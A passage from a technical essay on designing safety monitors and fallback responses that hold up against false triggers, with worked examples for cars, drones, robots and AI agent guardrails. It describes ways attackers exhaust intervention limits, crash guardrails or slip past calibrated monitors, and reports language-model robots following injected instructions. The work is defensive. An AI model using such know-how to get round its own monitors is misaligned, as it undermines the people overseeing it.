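| Without an independent clock | 5 of 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Without separate queues | 7 of 7, but later | 0 | 0 |
| Without overload control | 6 of 7 | 0 | 1 |

The experimenters matched the faults to the incidents, so seven out of seven is not a detection rate to expect in practice. The row without the clock, where two incidents passed as normal operation, is the most useful for designers. A monitor that runs only when a message arrives cannot detect that messages have stopped, so RV-Fabric uses a separate clock to wake the monitor once a second. With the clock, an attacker can no longer make the monitor report normal operation by stopping the messages, but the system still needs a response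 for when the monitor reports "unknown".

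## How can the response be kept safe when the alarm is false?

None of these defences stops every false trigger, so designers should assume that some will succeed and choose responses that do little harm when they do. The "do no harm" requirement for Auto GCAS has this aim. A pull-up that stalled the aircraft, for example, would violate it. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) treats the requirement as essential to any complete automatic ground collision avoidance system.

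A response that is harmless for one machine can be dangerous for another. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of monitors that approve or block robots' actions, concludes that each field needs its own fallback policies and standards of evidence.

### Braking in stages

In the earlier example, a car at 30 metres per second brakes at 8 metres per second squared for a false obstacle, and the driver behind needs a gap of 63.75 metres. Suppose the car brakes at only 4 and everything else stays the same. The two cars are closest after 4.5 seconds, when both are travelling at 12 metres per second. By then the gap has shrunk by

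2 × 4.5² − 3 × (4.5 − 1.5)² = 13.5 metres

A gap of 13.5 metres is therefore enough. (The earlier formula compares only where the cars stop, so it works only if the first car brakes at least as hard as the second.) But the first car now takes 112.5 metres to stop instead of 56.25. If a real obstacle is 80 metres ahead, the first car hits it at 16 metres per second (58 kilometres per hour).

The car can avoid much of this trade-off by braking mildly while it checks the obstacle, then braking fully if the checks confirm it. If the mild phase lasts τ seconds, the total stopping distance in metres is

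56.25 + 15τ − τ²

If a real obstacle is 80 metres away, the car can spend about 1.8 seconds checking if it brakes during the checks, but only 0.8 seconds if it doesn't.

| Response | Gap the follower needs | Result if an obstacle is really 80 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking at once | 63.75 m | Stops 23.75 m short |
| Mild braking throughout | 13.5 m | Hits it at 16 m/s |
| Mild for 1.75 seconds, then full | 40.6 m | Stops 0.6 m short |
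| Mild for 1.75 seconds, then no braking | 8.5 m | Hits it at 23 m/s |

The third row matters most for security. Even if the false obstacle passes every check and the car brakes fully, a driver two seconds (60 metres) behind can now stop in time. The attacker's best option is to make the obstacle appear closer. If it appears 60 metres ahead, the car has only a quarter of a second for mild braking, and below 56 metres it has none.

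Road-vehicle rules already contain parts of this approach. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines a warning phase directly before emergency braking, which begins when the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive a car within its lane, requires them to restore a lost following distance without harsh braking unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary (as reproduced on the legal database Lexploria).

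A draft Indian standard from ARAI, a vehicle-testing organisation, treats a collision risk as imminent when braking below 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the collision. For a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second, this definition covers any stationary obstacle within 90 metres. It limits hard braking to cases where gentler braking is not enough, but includes no test of whether the obstacle is real.

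### What justifies full braking?

The best evidence that an obstacle is real is a matching detection from a different type of sensor. Braking can provide more evidence, because a stationary obstacle should approach at the car's speed. After one second of mild braking, it should be 28 metres closer, rather than the 30 metres expected without braking. If an attacker injected a signal without tracking the car's speed, the obstacle's apparent distance would be off by 2 metres after one second and 6 metres after 1.75 seconds. A picture projected at a fixed spot would pass this test, so the car still needs the other sensor.

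The required certainty also depends on the traffic behind. Suppose the car must choose between full and mild braking throughout, with another car 60 metres behind. Full braking leads to a rear-end crash at 6.7 metres per second, whether or not the obstacle is real. Mild braking leads to a crash at 16.1 metres per second, but only if it is real. If harm grows with the square of the speed, full braking is better when the probability of a real obstacle exceeds

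6.7² / 16.1² ≈ 17 per cent

When no vehicle is behind the car, even a slight suspicion of an obstacle justifies full braking. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a car should measure the gap behind it before deciding how much evidence it needs to brake. However, an attacker who can fake a close follower may use this measurement to delay braking for a real obstacle.

### Checking the fallback plan before it is needed

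Mild braking works because a car can slow down almost anywhere. A drone has fewer places to land safely, so its controller should avoid positions from which it can't reach one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a way to do this for machines that navigate with a neural network and a camera. In MPC, or model predictive control, a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again.

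Their controller makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera, while the fallback plan uses only measurements that should remain reliable without it, such as speed and orientation. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can remain safe without the camera. In symbols, S is a recovery set if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ S for every state x in S and every allowed disturbance w

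Here g(x) stands for the remaining measurements, π is the rule that turns them into commands, and f gives the next state. A drone that has landed beside a road with its motors off is in such a set.

Both plans must begin with the same command, so the machine can still follow the rest of the fallback plan if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step. The controller also checks that the fallback plan works for every disturbance and camera error within set limits. If the camera fails, the machine follows the last fallback plan the controller checked.

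Like Black-Box Simplex, the method of Sinha and colleagues stores a checked sequence of commands, but it also allows for the loss of the sensor the machine normally uses to locate itself. Their safety theorem requires the alarm to come no later than the first excessive camera error. The theorem also covers false alarms, which only make the machine carry out a plan it has already checked.

In one simulation, a drone that had to cross a road slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that ended on the far side. A drone whose controller planned a fallback only after the camera had failed came down on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost its camera while landing. It broke off the landing and flew away, but a drone whose controller assumed the camera always worked crashed. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of the plans but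 not how well a real monitor would trigger them.

### Calibrating the monitor

For a realistic monitor, Sinha and colleagues use an anomaly score, which measures how much the current image differs from the training images. They record test runs and note the score when the camera's error first exceeds the limit. A method called conformal prediction turns these scores into an alarm threshold. For example, with 99 recorded failures and a chosen risk δ of 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the current score reaches the fifth-lowest recorded score (ignoring ties).

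The probability of missing a failure is then at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where n is the number of recorded failures and D measures how much conditions have changed since the recordings, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the bound is 6 per cent if nothing has changed.

They tested this with a simulated aircraft that had to stay within 6 metres of a runway's centre line while taxiing. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, they did 900 test runs. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every risk setting, and there were hardly any false alarms even at a setting as low as 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure, so some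 stops were needless.

An attacker can break several of the method's assumptions. The bound depends on D, and an image designed to produce a large error but a low anomaly score makes test conditions very different from those in the recordings. If D is close to 1, the bound guarantees nothing. The method also assumes that the remaining measurements are always accurate, so an attacker who can corrupt the speed sensor can also make the fallback fail.

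False triggers are less dangerous only with respect to the limits in the plan. In the simulation, those limits concerned the edges of the runway, so a sudden stop could still cause a collision with an aircraft taxiing close behind. The recovery set can also become unsafe if someone parks a vehicle on the landing site after the designers mark it as clear.

### When should normal operation resume?

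Sinha and colleagues' system never returns to normal operation after an alarm, so a brief false alarm ends the journey. If a system returns too readily, small changes near the threshold may repeatedly start and stop the response. Engineers call this chattering, and it can wear out motors and brakes.

The usual way to prevent repeated switching is to use separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. If a car enters the fallback when the gap ahead falls below 40 metres and leaves it when the gap exceeds 50, measurement noise of a metre or two no longer causes repeated switching. To cause it, an attacker has to shift the measured gap back and forth by more than 10 metres.

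Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, use this idea in a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path on a pavement. They combine the robot's sideways error and its heading error in a number V(x), which is zero when the robot is exactly on course. The fallback controller returns control only when

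V(x) ≤ αc

where c marks the edge of a region in which the fallback controller is certain to bring the robot back on course, and α is between 0 and 1. Because V grows with the square of the error, an α of 0.5 means that the error must fall to about 71 per cent of its value at the edge.

Their system can also choose between several fallback controllers, but it switches only to one with a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so with a finite number of controllers it cannot keep switching forever. They tested the system in simulations and on a real robot, where the switching checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The tests involved faults rather than forged positions, and all the switching rules rely on the robot's estimate of its position.

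Designers can also set a minimum dwell time, which is the shortest period the system must stay in a mode before leaving it. In the fallback mode, this stops the system from switching rapidly between modes, but it also lets an attacker hold the system there with less effort. If the dwell time is 10 seconds, a false signal that lasts 0.3 seconds and recurs every 10 seconds keeps the system in fallback continuously, although the attacker transmits only 3 per cent of the time. A minimum dwell time in normal operation is riskier, because the system would not respond to a real hazard during that period.

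Some machines do need a pause between responses. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that remove malware by restarting or restoring the controller. The controller sends no commands during a restart, so the paper calculates how long the machine can safely remain in each condition. In one design with redundant controllers, an attack disrupts control for up to four control cycles. The machine must then operate normally for a minimum number of cycles before it can withstand another attack.

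Suppose each restart lets a car drift 0.4 metres towards the edge of its lane, and normal control recovers 0.1 metres per second, so the car needs four seconds of normal driving between restarts. If an attacker forces a restart after every three seconds of normal driving, the car ends up 0.1 metres closer to the edge each time. If it starts with 0.9 metres to spare, it crosses the edge during the seventh restart. Al Maruf and colleagues exclude sensor spoofing and jamming from their threat model, so a designer who lets sensor alarms trigger restarts has to prevent such a sequence separately.

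### Limiting repeated interventions

Limiting how often a monitor may intervene reduces the harm from repeated false triggers. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such limits for AI agents. After an agent fails a task, the system diagnoses the failure and gives the agent advice for another attempt. A monitor then checks the new attempt and adds a short correction when the agent repeats itself or departs from the advice.

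The monitor needs specific evidence for each correction, waits between corrections, and chooses the least disruptive correction available. It gives some types of reminder at most three times per attempt. It also scores how far the agent has strayed and averages the scores over several steps. If the newest score has a weight of 0.3, a single jump from 0.2 to 1 raises the average only to 0.44, below the normal threshold of 0.50. A second score of 1 raises it to 0.61 and triggers a check. For destructive actions the threshold is 0.35, so the first score of 1 would be enough to trigger a check.

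Zhao and colleagues compared attempts with and without the monitor on 83 banking tasks that the agent had initially failed, with the agent receiving advice in both cases. Thirteen tasks succeeded only with the monitor, and three succeeded only without it. The monitor intervened an average of 11.3 times per task in the first group and 29.3 times in the second. In the second group, repeated warnings about a necessary action seem to have made the agent keep changing its plan instead of carrying it out.

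Three tasks are too few to establish a safe number of interventions, and difficult tasks may simply produce more warnings. On airline tasks, the monitor helped twice and did harm twice. No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that even mild text corrections can do harm if an attacker can trigger them often enough.

An attacker can also exploit a limit on the number of interventions. If a monitor may intervene three times and an attacker causes three false alarms, the monitor cannot respond to the real hazard that follows. Restoring one intervention every ten minutes shortens the unprotected period but does not remove it. Designers can reduce this risk by giving severe hazards a separate limit, or none, so that false alarms that are easy to cause cannot use up the interventions needed for severe hazards.

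When the system reaches the limit, it should also change how it operates rather than silence the monitor. After several doubtful alarms, a car could gradually slow to 24 metres per second and keep its emergency braking active. As the earlier calculation showed, at that speed a driver two seconds behind can stop in time even if the car brakes fully for a false obstacle.

### When the monitor itself fails

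A monitor that crashes or loses its inputs cannot decide whether an alarm is real, so its designers have to choose between fail-open and fail-closed in advance. Suppose the monitor is out of action for a time T, real hazards occur at a rate h, and each causes harm H. Failing open is better on average if

h·T·H < C

where C is the harm from stopping. An attack can change either side, because someone who disables the monitor can also create the hazard or choose the worst moment for a stop.

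Failing closed makes sense for an AI agent that makes payments, because an attacker may crash its guardrail on purpose. Suppose the guardrail fails for ten minutes, during which the agent would make 100 payments. If each delayed payment costs $1, failing closed costs $100. Failing open is cheaper when the failure is accidental. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and costs $5,000, the average loss is $50. But an attacker who crashes the guardrail could submit 20 fraudulent payments during the outage and steal $100,000.

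In a car with an attentive driver, automatic emergency braking should fail open, meaning that the car keeps driving without it. If the driver needs the system once in 50,000 hours, the chance of needing it during a ten-minute drive to the next exit is one in 300,000. Stopping in a motorway lane would almost certainly be more dangerous. An attacker who disables the system still has to create an emergency that the driver cannot handle. But the car should warn the driver, who may not otherwise know that the system is off.

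Engineers often favour failing closed because they count a needless stop only as lost time. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses the Large Hadron Collider, treats an unnecessary protective action as mainly a loss of availability. This is reasonable for a particle accelerator, where stopping ends much of the danger, but not for a car on a motorway. The paper also distinguishes fail-safe designs, which end a hazardous operation after a failure, from fault-tolerant ones, which keep working. A second, independent monitor can sometimes let a system keep working after the first one fails, so designers don't have to choose whether it should fail closed.

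The response can also reduce the system's functions without stopping it entirely. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, blocks all requests if an essential check fails but enters a "degraded-safe mode" if it loses a less important component. The payment agent could similarly keep making payments of up to $50 to known recipients. An attacker who submitted 20 payments would then get at most $1,000, and would need to control a known recipient's account to get any of it.

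In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) apply a similar idea to robots controlled by language models. Their system checks every proposed action against a mission that the operator has digitally signed. It blocks mission actions when it cannot complete the check, but still allows a small set of emergency actions that the operator approved in advance. In 240 attack trials, the language models followed a false instruction 109 times, and the system rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary.

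The signature stops a false sign from changing the robot's destination, but it doesn't show whether an obstacle is real. Chepuri and Srivastava mention attackers who keep a robot stopped with repeated false warnings. The emergency actions should therefore include moving the robot out of places where stopping is dangerous, such as a lift doorway or a level crossing.

Even a working guardrail can block almost everything if designers demand too much certainty. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a gate that checked an AI agent's use of tools was fully available at a safety target of 0.70 but nearly closed at 0.90. A gate for online comments, which used a stronger classifier, let through far more at 0.90 than the tool-use gate did. Better detection can therefore reduce the trade-off between safety and availability, while a stricter target alone mainly makes the system refuse more.

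### Asking a person

A person can often recognise a false alarm that software cannot, but this helps only if the machine can safely wait for that person to respond. The car with an obstacle 80 metres ahead has less than two seconds, while a drone that hovers for a minute before landing gives an operator time to choose where it should land.

Designers must also decide what the system does if nobody answers. Under UN Regulation 157, as reproduced by the industry site MarkLines, an automated lane-keeping system must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The driver can also override the system at any time. A remote operator offers weaker protection, because an attacker who causes the false alarm may also be able to jam the connection. The default response must therefore be acceptable without human help.

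Remote help can also run out, as it did when many Waymo taxis asked for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut. The ten workers in the earlier example take two minutes per request, so they can answer five a minute. Normally two requests arrive each minute. If an attack adds six more per minute, the queue grows by three a minute. After 20 minutes, 60 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits 12 minutes for a worker. Even if the attack stops then, the queue takes another 20 minutes to clear.

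More staff would help, but an operator cannot keep enough people on duty for the largest possible attack. The operator can answer requests in order of urgency instead of arrival, so that a vehicle blocking an ambulance comes before one waiting in a car park. Workers can also give one answer to many vehicles with the same problem, such as vehicles that need to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. A wrong or forged group answer would affect all those vehicles at once, so it should require stronger approval. Chepuri and Srivastava's system, for example, requires several people to approve high-risk actions.

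Frequent requests can also make people careless. If 99 of 100 alarms are false, a worker who dismisses all of them is right 99 per cent of the time but misses the only real hazard. The request should therefore include the evidence, such as the camera image and the conflicting LiDAR reading, rather than just a button to continue.

### Keeping the evidence

After a false trigger, investigators need to know whether to repair a fault or look for an attacker. One event is rarely enough to tell, but patterns across many vehicles can help.

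| Pattern in the logs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One vehicle raises false alarms in many places | A fault in that vehicle |
| Many vehicles begin to raise them after the same update | A software fault or a malicious update |
| One model raises them at the same place on sunny afternoons | A shadow or reflection |
| Different models raise them at one place for a few hours | A forged signal or temporary interference |

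These comparisons require the time and place of each alarm. UN Regulation 160 on crash data recorders in cars and vans, as reproduced on EUR-Lex, excludes the location, the date and time, and the vehicle's identification number from the data it covers. This protects drivers' privacy, but investigators cannot use the data alone to find out whether ten cars braked at the same bridge on the same day. Manufacturers can keep these details in a separate log with strict access rules and a short storage period.

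The log should also contain the original sensor data from before the alarm, the calculated value, the threshold, the software version and any action by the driver or operator. If an entry contains only "obstacle detected", investigators cannot tell whether the obstacle was a person, a projected image or a forged LiDAR echo. If the sensors produce 100 megabytes a second, a 30-second recording takes 3 gigabytes, and an attacker could fill a 300-gigabyte store with 100 false alarms. The system should therefore send the first recordings elsewhere before it overwrites them. It should also save occasional samples when there is no alarm, because an attack that suppresses the alarm also prevents the recording.

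Chepuri and Srivastava label every piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a camera or a retrieved document, and copy the label into the log. Investigators can then trace a changed destination to text that the camera read. The log also makes tampering visible by linking its entries with a hash, a short code calculated from the data:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

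Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. But an attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the robot should regularly send its newest hash to a computer the attacker cannot reach.
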